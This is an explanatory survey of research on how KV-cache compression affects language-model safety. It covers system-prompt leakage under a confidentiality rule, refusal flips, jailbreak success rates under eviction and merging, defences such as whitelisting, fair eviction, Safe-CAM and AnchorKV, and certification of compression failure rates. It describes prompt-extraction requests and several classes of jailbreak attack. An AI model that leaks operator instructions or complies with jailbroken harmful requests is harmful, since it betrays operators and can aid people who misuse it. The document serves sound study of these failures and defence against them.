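Operators often want to keep their system prompts secret, because the prompts may be commercially valuable and can help users get around their restrictions. Chen and colleagues tested whether KV-cache compression makes a model reveal them. They put a confidentiality rule before each IFEval instruction, telling the model to answer questions about its instructions only with "I can't assist with that request." They then asked it, without trying to trick it, to repeat all previous instructions without modification.

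They measured leakage by ROUGE-L recall, the share of a reference text's words that appear in the reply in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the secret instruction is "Answer in French and use no commas" and the reply is "I must answer in French without commas", four of the seven words match, so the score is 0.57.

At high retention, leakage was low because the models obeyed the rule. It rose as retention fell, most sharply under StreamingLLM, even though the models still followed the task instruction well. At very low retention it fell again, because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. Roughly,

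leakage ≈ (chance that the model ignores the rule) × (share of the task text it can still reproduce)

In an invented example with three retention levels, from high to low, the first factor might go from 0.05 to 0.9 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0.6 to 0.1. Leakage, their product, would then go from 0.05 to 0.54 to 0.10. It is highest at the middle level, so low leakage under heavy compression doesn't mean that milder compression is safe.

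Word overlap is an imperfect measure of disclosure. A reply that paraphrases the instructions can reveal everything and still score close to zero. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the rule's own text the models repeated, but this score can overstate disclosure. The required refusal makes up 6 of the rule's 56 words, so a model that refuses correctly still scores about 0.11. As an alternative, they had a Gemma 4 model rate each leak by meaning on a scale from 0 to 4, but only for Llama3's replies.

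### Order and eviction bias

When Chen and colleagues moved the confidentiality rule behind the task instruction, the models became much worse at following the task as retention fell. The 200-token example shows why, since with the task first and the rule last, a 100-token StreamingLLM cache contains the whole rule but only 60 of the task's 160 tokens (37.5%). Putting the rule last is therefore an easy way to protect it from this policy, but the policy then evicts more of the task instruction.

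Other policies have biases of their own. Chen and colleagues counted the surviving tokens of each instruction and suggest these explanations:

| Policy | Instruction it favours | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The later one | It keeps the most recent tokens |
| SnapKV | The later one | The tokens that score the prompt belong to the later instruction |
| H2O | The later one | Tokens attend mostly to nearby tokens |
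| TOVA | The confidentiality rule, in either order | Commands may attract more attention |
| K-Norm | The earlier one, slightly | Earlier tokens seem to have shorter keys |

The original H2O favours early tokens, but the version in this test divides each token's total attention score by the number of later tokens, which removes much of that advantage.

StreamingLLM and SnapKV had the strongest bias and were the most likely to leak the prompt. Removing equal shares of both instructions helps little if the policy keeps the wrong words. K-Norm came closest to equal shares, but it also leaked the prompt and followed the task poorly.

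### Required tokens and fair eviction

Chen and colleagues propose one repair for each problem, and neither needs a larger cache. The first is a whitelist of tokens that the policy may not evict. Let S be the set of all n tokens in the prompt, I the set that the policy keeps, b the number of tokens in I, and R the required tokens. The constraint is

R ⊆ I, with |I| = b

The original policy then chooses the remaining b − |R| tokens from those outside R. In the experiments, R consisted of the rule's words "DO NOT DISCLOSE AND ONLY REPLY WITH" and the refusal sentence.

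Suppose the whitelist covers 15 tokens of the 40-token rule, none of which are sinks. StreamingLLM fills the remaining 85 places with the four sinks and the latest 81 tokens. The cache then holds 19 tokens of the rule, including the decisive ones, and 81 tokens of the task.

The second repair, fair eviction, requires the same retention for each instruction. For two instructions X and Y with n_X and n_Y tokens, of which the policy keeps b_X and b_Y,

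b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

The software gives each instruction a budget proportional to its length, b_X = b × n_X / n rounded to a whole number, and runs the policy separately on each. In the example, the rule gets 100 × 40 / 200 = 20 tokens and the task gets 80, half of each. The version for StreamingLLM sets the four sinks aside first and divides the other 96 places, which leaves 22 tokens for the rule and 78 for the task.

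For H2O, SnapKV and TOVA, the repair also scores each token using only attention from tokens in the same instruction, so the task instruction no longer influences which words of the rule stay in the cache.

Equal retention is not always the best choice, because a short prohibition may matter more than a long description of style. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried partial corrections:

b_X = λ × (fair budget) + (1 − λ) × (budget under the original policy)

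With λ = 0.5, the rule in the example would get 12 tokens, halfway between 4 and 20. The experiments covered six values of λ at ten retention levels, and a setting counted as optimal if no other had both less leakage and better task accuracy. For StreamingLLM with the rule first, the original policy was optimal at only two levels, full correction at seven and λ = 0.8 at eight. There was far less to correct with the rule last, where the original policy was optimal at seven levels and full correction at eight.

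### Gains by policy

To compare the repairs, Chen and colleagues give task accuracy and leakage equal weight:

gain = ½ (accuracy after − accuracy before) + ½ (leakage before − leakage after)

A gain of 0.22 could mean, for example, that leakage fell by 0.44 with no change in accuracy. These are the average gains at retentions of 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, with the rule first:

| Policy | Whitelist, Llama3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
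|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

The average gain is positive in all 20 cases, but in five of them the reported spread is larger than the gain. When the average also includes retentions of 70% to 90%, most gains shrink, and fair eviction makes K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5 (−0.007).

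The StreamingLLM result is the best evidence that eviction bias causes leakage, because fair eviction changes only how StreamingLLM divides its cache slots between the two instructions, and it produced the largest gain on both models. The wording of the rule may also have helped, because the fair version keeps the end of each instruction, and this rule happens to end by forbidding the model to include the instructions in its reply.

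The prompts were also much shorter than those that operators have reason to compress. Chen and colleagues could not test the whitelist below 30% retention because the required tokens no longer fitted in the cache. If the whitelisted phrase takes about 20 tokens, many prompts had fewer than 100. They therefore repeated the tests with longer prompts, made of examples for a question-classification task. At 1,000 to 2,000 words the results were similar, and at 2,000 to 3,000 words leakage rose less. At 3,000 to 4,000 words the models revealed the prompt even with a full cache, although the confidentiality rule was by then longer and more forceful. Such a rule is therefore a weak safeguard even without compression, and compression can weaken it further.

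Both repairs require someone to divide the prompt by hand, either into instructions or into essential and expendable words. Chen and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this, or that software could treat each sentence as a separate instruction, but they tested neither.

Calculating exactly which entries to keep is impractical. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, Geh, Chen and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of entries can reproduce a head's output within a given error. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently, and the real problem is harder because the later queries are not yet known. Their own method keeps entries at random with known probabilities, then uses those probabilities to correct the attention weights. It was competitive with the usual policies on average and more consistent across tasks.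 StreamingLLM, by contrast, ranked first on one question-answering task with a Llama model and last on a task of finding one hidden item among several similar ones. Geh and colleagues did not test whether their method reduces leakage.

### Facts and rules in long conversations

Chen and colleagues compressed only fixed prompts, which an operator can inspect and mark up in advance. In a conversation, important information can appear at any point, and the policy has to select what to keep before anyone asks about it.

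*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 artificial conversations of 30 rounds each. In each conversation, the user mentions two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy or an emergency contact, between requests for reminders and shopping lists. The software then compresses the conversation's cache to 20% of its full size before the user asks about the facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled 97% of the facts with a full cache, but only 0% to 1% with five compression policies, including StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV, even though the sinks stayed in the cache.

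SnapKV's recall was 83% when the prompt it compressed included the question. Tests set up this way can therefore make a policy look much safer than it would be in a running conversation.

Protecting sinks and recent text also used most of the budget. The software evicted tokens in blocks of eight, and a typical conversation had about 161 blocks. At 20% retention, it kept 32 blocks. Sinks and recent text took about 25 of these, leaving about seven for the policy to choose by score. H2O ranked the blocks containing the facts between 16th and 59th, which was above average but too low for them to be kept. Recall under H2O rose to 43% at 40% retention, 80% at 60% and 96.5% at 80%.

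Zhu and colleagues recommend storing critical facts outside the cache and reinserting them when needed. In their first attempt, they had the same model extract these facts from the conversation, which raised recall to 51%. In the remaining cases, recall failed because the model had not extracted the fact. An operator's own rules don't need to be extracted, because the operator already has the text and can send it again.

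In 99% of the failures with a compressed cache, the model asked the user to repeat the missing fact instead of inventing one. When a prohibition is lost, there is no such warning, because the model does what the user asks. Eviction also does not reliably delete private information. When the question was available to the policies that score tokens by the current query, 86% of the blocks containing the facts survived.

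Whitelisting may not be enough in very long sessions, even if it covers the right tokens. In *PACE*, Chatterjee (2026) ran coding sessions of 100,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B with a cache of 2,048 tokens. One policy used advance information about which earlier definitions each later step would need, and kept over 99% of those tokens. The model still passed only 64% of the checks when the definitions were 90,000 tokens back, compared with 93% at 2,000 tokens. The protected keys retained their original positions, so their distance from the current query grew as the session continued.

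Chatterjee's remedy is to renumber the kept tokens, much as StreamingLLM does, so that none is more than 8,192 positions from the query. With both protection and renumbering, the model passed 97% to 100% of the checks at every distance. In a separate test on new tasks, the model scored 63% with either measure alone and 97% with both. On Mistral-7B, adding renumbering to protection brought no statistically significant gain in the main coding test.

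A StreamingLLM-style cache, which keeps positions close but does not protect older text, passed none of the checks in sessions of 300,000 and one million tokens. Its answers contained only 11% and 8%, respectively, of the facts from the start of the session. These tests used definitions in code rather than rules of conduct, but a whitelisted confidentiality rule would get farther from the query in the same way if the software left its position unchanged.

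## Refusals under eviction and merging

Training builds refusal of harmful requests into a model's weights, so a model can refuse even after eviction has deleted its whole system prompt. But it still relies on the cache to identify what the user is asking for, so a damaged cache can change the reply. The most serious outcome is a refusal flip, in which the model refuses a harmful request with its full cache but complies after compression. Refusal flips are hard to count because compression can also change how a model words its refusals.

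### What counts as a refusal

Researchers usually score replies automatically. A keyword filter searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and treats any reply without one as compliance. A content judge, which can be a trained classifier or another language model, reads the reply and decides whether it provides what the harmful request asked for. The two methods disagree on several kinds of reply:

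| Reply | Keyword filter | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock phrase | Refusal | Refusal |
| Refusal in other words | Compliance | Refusal |
| Off-topic or garbled text | Compliance | Refusal |
| Apology followed by a harmful answer | Refusal | Compliance |
| Harmful answer | Compliance | Compliance |

The second and third rows matter most for compressed caches. If a model starts to refuse in unusual words or loses track of the question, a keyword filter falsely indicates a loss of safety, while a content judge indicates no change even if the model has become useless.

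### Fewer stock phrases, nearly the same refusals

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, scored the same replies with both methods. (This is not the group that studied system-prompt leakage.) Each of their 200 prompts contained safety instructions, 2,048 tokens of harmless filler and a harmful request. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct processed each whole prompt and answered it twice, once with the full cache and once with 30% of it retained. The eviction policy, which worked like StreamingLLM, kept the first four tokens and the request but evicted most of the safety instructions and the filler.

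The keyword filter detected refusals in 98.0% of replies with the full cache and 80.5% after eviction. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, gave refusal rates of 99.0% before eviction and 99.5% after. The rate also did not decline under a second content judge, based on a small Llama model (95.0% and 95.5%). The classifier labelled only one of the 200 replies after eviction as harmful, so by that measure there was at most one refusal flip.

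A human annotator then read 56 replies on which the keyword filter and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. In 51 cases the model had refused without using a stock phrase. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions was 50% in both conditions, although a test this small could miss a loss of several points.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison under other conditions. The table gives the fall in the refusal rate from full cache to 30% retention, in percentage points. A negative number is a rise:

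| Setting | Keyword filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| No system prompt | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 512 tokens of filler | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| No filler | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| SnapKV instead of the StreamingLLM-style policy | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Same model with 4-bit weights | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Official HarmBench requests | 4.5 | 4.5 |

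The Llama result is the most extreme. After eviction, the keyword filter found refusals in only 39% of Llama's replies, while the classifier found them in all. The two methods disagree on 122 replies, more than twice as many as the annotator labelled in total. Some of these replies may be off-topic or garbled, which the classifier would also count as safe.

### What protecting more early tokens restores

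To see whether the loss of early tokens caused the change in wording, Chen and colleagues protected more of them while keeping 30% retention:

| Refusals found by | 4 tokens protected | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 80.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Classifier | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Protecting 64 tokens recovers 7 of the 17.5 lost points, and protecting 128 recovers no more. The first token, this model's main sink, was in the cache in every run, so the sink cannot explain this recovery.

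Keyword-detected refusals fell by 20 points even without a system prompt, so losing the safety instructions cannot fully explain the drop either. Chen and colleagues suggest that long contexts put early tokens under "cache pressure". But the share of cache entries lost cannot be the whole cause, because a prompt without filler also loses 70% of its entries, and its rate of keyword-detected refusals did not change. Missing turn markers are another possible cause. If the filler came after the marker that opens the user's turn, eviction deleted that marker too, and Garcia's experiments showed how much such boundary tokens can matter.

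These results bear on a remedy that Gupta proposed in *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression* (2025), a code repository with an accompanying report. According to Chen and colleagues, Gupta found that eviction made a model less safe and countered this by pinning policy tokens, which exempts the text of the safety rules from eviction. Pinning can preserve a rule that the model needs to read, but it cannot prevent a change that also occurs when the prompt contains no such rule.

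### Evidence of real refusal flips

On the official HarmBench requests, the classifier's refusal rate fell as well, from 97.0% to 92.5%. The keyword rate fell from 91.0% to 86.5%. This suggests that the model really did comply more often, and the reported statistics show how many replies changed. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every request that got the same verdict in both conditions. If b requests changed from refusal to compliance and c changed the other way, with b larger than c, then

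p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ, with n = b + c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The refusal rate fell by nine requests in 200, and the reported p of 0.035 fits only b = 12 and c = 3. Eviction therefore caused 12 refusal flips and prevented three harmful answers.

A p-value of 0.035 is weak evidence on its own. The study compared classifier rates in nine settings, and nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance up to 37% of the time. However, the same calculation gives similar results for two other settings, with five refusal flips using 4-bit weights, four without a system prompt, and no changes in the opposite direction in either setting. Eviction probably causes some refusal flips in this small model, but far fewer than the keyword filter suggests.

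### Attacks that compression weakens

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Compression can affect the attack as well as the refusal. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks based on 50 harmful requests against four models with about seven billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the reply the highest score for harmfulness. They decided against keyword scoring because it counted many failed attacks as successful when the cache was compressed.

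The table gives success rates in per cent for three classes of attack. CAM is a merging method, which the next part explains:

| Attack class | Cache | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten requests | Full | 27 | 82 | 90 | 78 |
| | SnapKV, 32 tokens | 0 | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| | SnapKV, 128 tokens | 6 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| Encoded requests (one encoding) | Full | 42 | 82 | 54 | 92 |
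| | SnapKV, 10% retention | 40 | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| | SnapKV, 50% retention | 50 | 70 | 32 | 78 |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | Full | 0 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| | SnapKV, 512 tokens | 0 | 50 | 88 | 2 |
| | CAM, 512 tokens | 34 | 72 | 84 | 2 |

A fourth class, in which software searches for text that makes the model comply, also became less successful. With a 32-token SnapKV cache, its success rate fell from 54% to 16% on Llama-2 and from 86% to 76% on Vicuna.

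Ma and colleagues call this accidental robustness and give two reasons for it. First, many attacks draw the model's attention away from the harmful words, so a policy that ranks tokens by attention evicts those words, leaving the model without the request it was meant to answer. Second, an attacker who tunes the text on a full-cache model is tuning it for a different system from the one that replies. In one example, the attack looked successful on the full-cache model, but the model with SnapKV refused.

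*RobustKV* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the first effect as a deliberate defence, removing critical tokens of the harmful request from the cache. The effect is much less dependable when it is an accidental by-product of compression. When SnapKV kept 128 tokens instead of 32, it no longer gave three of the four models any real protection against rewritten requests. A model that keeps only 32 tokens of a prompt may also be unable to answer harmless requests, and the judge would count its confused replies to harmful ones as failed attacks. Ma and colleagues tested harmless tasks only with a larger cache of 1,024 tokens, so their results cannot show whether the smaller cache made the models safer or only less capable.

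The same doubt applies to quantisation. The success rate of encoded requests on Qwen2.5 fell from 92% to 6% with a 4-bit cache, but that precision can ruin this model's output altogether. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that rounding error can also make models refuse less often.

### How merging can undo refusals

Merging tries to save some of the information that eviction would delete. When CAM removes token i, it may add that token's value vector to the value of a later token j that stays in the cache. In simplified form:

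v′_j = v_j + v_i

Deleting token i removes α_i v_i from the head's output. Merging it into token j replaces that term with α_j v_i, which is correct only if the two tokens have the same attention weight. If α_i is 0.01 and α_j is 0.05, the output contains five times too much of v_i. The error grows as more values are merged into the same token. It would be especially large for an attention sink, since a sink with a weight of 0.8 would add 80% of v_i to the output at every later step. Merging software should therefore keep other tokens' values out of the sink as well as protect the sink from deletion.

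Merging caused the clearest increase in harmful compliance that Ma and colleagues found. Attacks with harmful examples in the prompt never succeeded on Llama-2 with a full cache or with SnapKV. With the merging method CAM, they succeeded in 20% to 34% of cases across six cache sizes, with no clear trend. Each rate comes from one run on 50 requests, so the differences between sizes mean little, but a rise from 0 to 17 successes is too large to be due to chance.

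Vicuna also became more vulnerable at most cache sizes, while Qwen2.5 hardly changed. Attacks on Mistral already succeeded 80% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model itself, because the system prompts for Llama-2 and Mistral included an instruction to avoid harmful content and those for Vicuna and Qwen2.5 did not.

The damage in Llama-2 begins in the earliest layers. When Ma and colleagues allowed merging only in the first layer, 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 34% when they allowed it in the first two. They also compared the model's hidden states with a refusal direction, the average difference between its hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. With CAM, harmful requests of this type no longer stood out from harmless ones along that direction.

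Their repair, Safe-CAM, makes each head less likely to merge the more it has already merged:

P = P₀ / (1 + 0.1 × H)

P₀ is CAM's original probability of merging and H is the number of merges the head has made so far. Ten merges halve the probability, and 90 reduce it to a tenth. With Safe-CAM, the attack's success rate on Llama-2 fell back to 0%.

Safe-CAM also repaired much more than refusals. These are Llama-2's scores on harmless tasks with a 1,024-token cache:

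| Cache | Questions on scientific papers | Questions across several documents | Summaries of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.18 | 31.25 | 25.39 |
| CAM | 0.88 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Safe-CAM | 18.92 | 26.23 | 19.88 |

CAM made the model almost useless on these tasks, so the lost refusals were part of much wider damage. Safe-CAM may work simply because it merges less. As H grows, Safe-CAM approaches plain eviction, and SnapKV, which only evicts, had already kept the success rate at 0%.

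Encoders that compress a text before the model reads it also pack many tokens into fewer vectors, and they have a similar effect. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) found that refusals became weaker across several model families, even though the compressed representations preserved the text's content well.

### A policy that penalises harmful-looking tokens

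Ni and Lao (2026) found in *AnchorKV* that eviction made attacks more successful. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FastKV, which processes all tokens up to a chosen layer and passes only the highest-scoring ones to later layers. In these attacks, a language model writes text to accompany the harmful request. At 25% retention, the success rate, averaged over ten random seeds, rose from 44.0% to 50.6% when the attacking model was Llama-3.1 itself, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when it was a Mistral model.

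Ni and Lao's explanation and Ma and colleagues' account of accidental robustness both start from the observation that the attack draws attention away from the harmful words, which the policy then evicts. Ni and Lao conclude that the attack succeeds because the later layers receive too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal, while Ma and colleagues conclude that it fails because the model no longer has the information about what to answer.

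Much of this disagreement may come from scoring. Ni and Lao used a keyword filter, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. This includes harmless answers to what is left of the request, which a content judge would count as failed attacks. Ni and Lao also saw the compressed model produce stock safety text unrelated to the request, such as lists of mental-health resources, which the filter also counts as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase. The true increase in compliance could therefore be much smaller than reported.

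AnchorKV changes which tokens FastKV keeps. Before deployment, Ni and Lao average the keys that one layer computes for a set of harmful prompts, and do the same for harmless prompts with similar wording. The difference between the two averages is the harm anchor. During prefill, each token gets a harm score h_t, which measures how far its key points along the anchor, and the policy ranks tokens by

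score_t = a_t − λ × ā × max(h_t − θ, 0)

Here a_t is FastKV's attention-based score, ā is its average, θ is a threshold halfway between the typical scores for harmful and harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token with the median score for harmful prompts exceeds θ by about 0.33. With λ = 10, it loses 3.3 times the average attention score, which is enough to evict most tokens. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt from the penalty. This exemption is weaker than sink protection, because an exempt token still has to rank high enough to stay in the cache.

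| λ | Attack success | Average LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68% | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 47.55 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.48 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.57 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.68 |

With the penalty set to λ = 10, the attack success rate falls by four fifths, and the score on long-text tasks drops by about one point. Stronger penalties remove so much of the prompt that the attack success rate, at least as measured by keyword count, rises above its original level.

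The improvement is hard to reconcile with the explanation that attacks succeed because eviction removes harmful words. A policy that removes more of those words should let more attacks succeed. The remaining part of the prompt may trigger a standard refusal, but the experiments do not test this. They also do not measure how often AnchorKV makes the model refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. The anchor and the test requests come from the same dataset, so the method may work less well on other kinds of request.

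### How policy and prompt length change the result

Differences between policies are easiest to see when the model and the attacks stay the same. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Matters*, tested five policies on a set of jailbreak prompts. They call their measure attack success rate but treat lower scores as worse, so it appears to be the share of attacks that the model resisted. With a full cache it was 89.0%:

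| Retention | StreamingLLM | H2O | SnapKV | PyramidKV | ChunkKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 71.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 88.0% |

PyramidKV gives later layers a smaller cache, and ChunkKV keeps or evicts whole runs of neighbouring tokens. StreamingLLM did worst at 10% retention, although it always keeps the sinks. Liu and colleagues suggest that compression removes safety-related words from the system prompt. SnapKV lost far less, and it also left the keyword rate unchanged in the Qwen2.5-3B test. It scores tokens using the end of the prompt, which usually contains the request, so it tends to keep the text the model needs to interpret that request.

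Prompt length determines whether eviction removes part of the request. At 30% retention, the cache for a prompt with 2,048 tokens of filler still holds more than 600 tokens, so a policy that favours recent text keeps the whole request. The model can still recognise the request as harmful, and eviction mostly changes the wording of its refusal. With a short jailbreak prompt and a budget of a few dozen tokens, the policy has to evict part of the request, and the model may miss the harm, misunderstand the question or produce nothing useful.

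## Testing and monitoring compressed caches in deployment

An average score can hold steady or even rise while compression makes some replies much worse. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code completion. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.0 points out of 100 with its full cache and 75.2 with 35% of it, yet 3% of the requests lost more than ten points. With ReFreeKV, a method that chooses how much of the cache to keep for each request, the average over 12 tasks fell only from 32.1 to 32.0, but 20% of the requests in one trivia task lost more than ten points.

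Better replies to other users do not help the user whose request fails. Operators can limit such failures by testing a compression policy on sample requests before deployment, or by calculating a bound on the error while the model runs.

### Certifying a failure rate before use

Kang and colleagues answer each test request twice, once with the full cache and once with the compressed one, and score both answers from 0 to 1. They count a request as materially degraded if compression lowers its score by more than a chosen tolerance, 0.10 in their main tests. They approve a compression policy only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that it materially degrades fewer than 5% of requests.

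If a policy degrades at least 5% of requests, the chance that n independent test requests all pass is at most 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 0.05 at n = 59, so 59 requests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 requests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A test this small also rejects many acceptable policies. One that degrades 3% of requests would pass only 17% of the time, since 0.97⁵⁹ is about 0.17. Larger tests can allow some failures. With K failures among n requests, the policy passes if

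P(at most K failures in n requests, at a true rate of 5%) ≤ 0.05

The test allows at most one failure in 93 requests, or 47 in 1,200. A policy that degrades 3% of requests would pass the 1,200-request test about 97% of the time.

To choose a retention, Kang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They fix the tolerance, the limit and the list of candidates in advance, from 80% retention down to 20% in steps of five points.
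2. They test the candidates in that order on calibration requests and stop at the first one that does not pass.
3. They deploy the last candidate that passed, or the full cache if none did.

Testing several candidates does not weaken the guarantee, because the procedure can approve a bad candidate only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches. The candidates can use any eviction policy, including one with boundary protection or fair eviction. But an operator who compares several policies on the same requests and picks the best one needs fresh requests to certify it.

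These are the lowest retentions that Kang and colleagues certified, using 100 calibration requests per task. The RULER texts were 32,000 tokens long:

| Policy | LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B | LongBench, Mistral-7B | RULER, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 75% | 70% | Full cache |
| Ada-KV | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| DefensiveKV | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| Layer-DefensiveKV | 35% | 45% | 35% |

DefensiveKV accounts for changes in which tokens matter, and Layer-DefensiveKV also divides the budget among layers. On RULER, SnapKV degraded 135 of 1,300 requests (10.4%) at 80% retention, so the procedure returned to the full cache. A retention level between 80% and 100% might have passed, but the researchers did not test any.

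On separate LongBench requests, the failure rate was below 5% for seven of the eight certified combinations. It was 5.08% for the eighth, one request over the limit, which is compatible with a true rate below 5%.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to requests like those in the calibration set. SnapKV passed at 75% retention on LongBench, but in *WitCert*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that SnapKV at the same retention cut Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 4,000-token RULER texts from 94.3 to 55.0. They compressed the text before the model received the question, and the serving software gave no sign of a problem.

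The limit also applies to the mix of tasks as a whole, not to each task. On RULER, Layer-DefensiveKV degraded 3.5% of all test requests but 29% of those that asked for the most common words in a text. That task accounted for 29 of the 46 failures. Operators whose users mostly send such requests would see far more failures than they would expect from the certificate.

Including requests that already score zero with the full cache makes a policy look safer, because compression cannot lower their scores. In the LongBench test, 253 of 1,200 requests scored zero with the full cache. Layer-DefensiveKV's 48 failures are 4.0% of all requests but 5.1% of the 947 that scored above zero with the full cache.

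Random variation has the opposite effect. In vLLM, a model that always picks the most probable token can still give different answers between runs, because the other requests in a batch affect rounding. Zhang ran a reasoning model several times with an uncompressed cache, and any two runs disagreed on about 47 of 500 mathematics problems. If half of these changed from right to wrong, 4.7% of requests would count as degraded even without compression, more than the 3.9% (47 in 1,200) that the test allows. Operators should therefore compare repeated full-cache runs first.

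### Bounding the error during use

Runtime methods calculate a bound for the request the model is processing, so they don't depend on how well the test requests match it. The two described here are for quantised caches. Both keep exact 16-bit entries in a separate store so the software can restore them.

Calver (2026), in *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention*, stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4 bits, in blocks of 16 tokens. At each step, the software first estimates every block's share of the attention from the 8-bit keys. It then loads exact keys for the blocks that together receive 99.5% of it, up to a maximum number of blocks. A strong sink's block normally qualifies without a special rule. For each head, the difference between the output with quantised entries and the output with exact ones satisfies

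‖o_quantised − o_exact‖ ≤ 2Va e^(2c) (e^(2c) − 1) + (ρ_1 η_1 + ρ_2 η_2 + …)

The first term covers errors in keys. V is the length of the longest value vector, c is the largest possible error in a score, and a is the estimated share of attention on blocks that still use 8-bit keys. With Calver's typical c of 0.18 and a = 0.005, this term is about 0.006V. The second term covers errors in values, where ρ_b is the attention on block b and η_b is the largest error in any of its value vectors.

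The software restores more exact entries in four situations:

| Trigger | What it restores | Frequency at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated key error is too large | Exact keys for more blocks | Nearly every step |
| A block's attention times its value error exceeds 0.05 | Exact values for that block | Nearly every step |
| The 8-bit keys may have misidentified the block with the most attention | All entries for that head | 1% to 2% of head computations, by Calver's count |
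| A basic assumption of the bound fails | All entries for that layer | Never in 500 steps |

In a test of finding ten facts in a text of 64,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% with a full-precision cache, 5% with the quantised cache alone and 66% with the quantised cache and these checks. However, the bound is not a strict limit on the error. Its median at this length was 0.22 on RULER, but its largest value was 13.6. Calver assumes that the software recomputed the heads with such large bounds, but the logs do not confirm this, and the software recomputes a head when its ranking of blocks is doubtful, not when its bound is large.

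The checks also slow generation, which took 2.7 times as long as with an uncompressed cache at 8,000 tokens and 4.8 times as long at 128,000. Much of the slowdown may come from the prototype rather than the checks. At 64,000 tokens, each step took 63 milliseconds with the uncompressed cache, 244 with the prototype without checks, and 260 with the checks on. Including its buffer for exact entries, the method used 4.6 times as much GPU memory as an uncompressed cache at 8,000 tokens, but 18% less at 128,000. It also needs space in ordinary system memory for a complete 16-bit copy of the cache.

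WitCert bounds how much attention moves to the wrong tokens. If α_j are the weights computed from the quantised keys and α*_j are the exact ones, this amount is

TV = ½ (|α_1 − α*_1| + … + |α_t − α*_t|)

When the software quantises a key, it also stores 16 numbers that describe the size of the rounding error in different groups of channels. Rotary position encoding rotates the error but does not change its length, so these numbers stay valid at any distance. From them and the current query, the software calculates the largest possible score error c_j for each token. Then

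TV ≤ ½ (A² − 1), with A = α_1 exp(c_1) + … + α_t exp(c_t)

A sink strongly affects this bound. Suppose it has a weight of 0.8. If its score error is at most 0.1 and every other token's is at most 0.5, the bound is 0.24. If the two limits are swapped, the bound is 0.69. When the bound exceeds a threshold, such as 0.2, the software can restore the blocks that contribute most to it, or the whole head, and recompute attention.

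This bound applies to any quantisation method that gives each token a reconstructed key, but it is often too loose to guarantee anything. At 4 bits it was about 1,300 times the true value, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because TV cannot exceed 1. The bound can still help choose which entries to restore first. Wei and colleagues report that restoring entries in this way raised the score of a simple 8-bit cache on hard RULER tasks from 22.8 to 79.7, about the same as without compression.

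For an 8-bit quantiser that adds random offsets before rounding, they derive a tighter bound that holds with 99% probability for a whole request. Across three models and three kinds of text, 54% to 81% of steps met the limits on both key and value errors, and the rest would need exact entries. The proof assumes that queries do not depend on the rounding errors, which is false when a model continues from its own output, but they found no violation in 1,000 freely generated replies.

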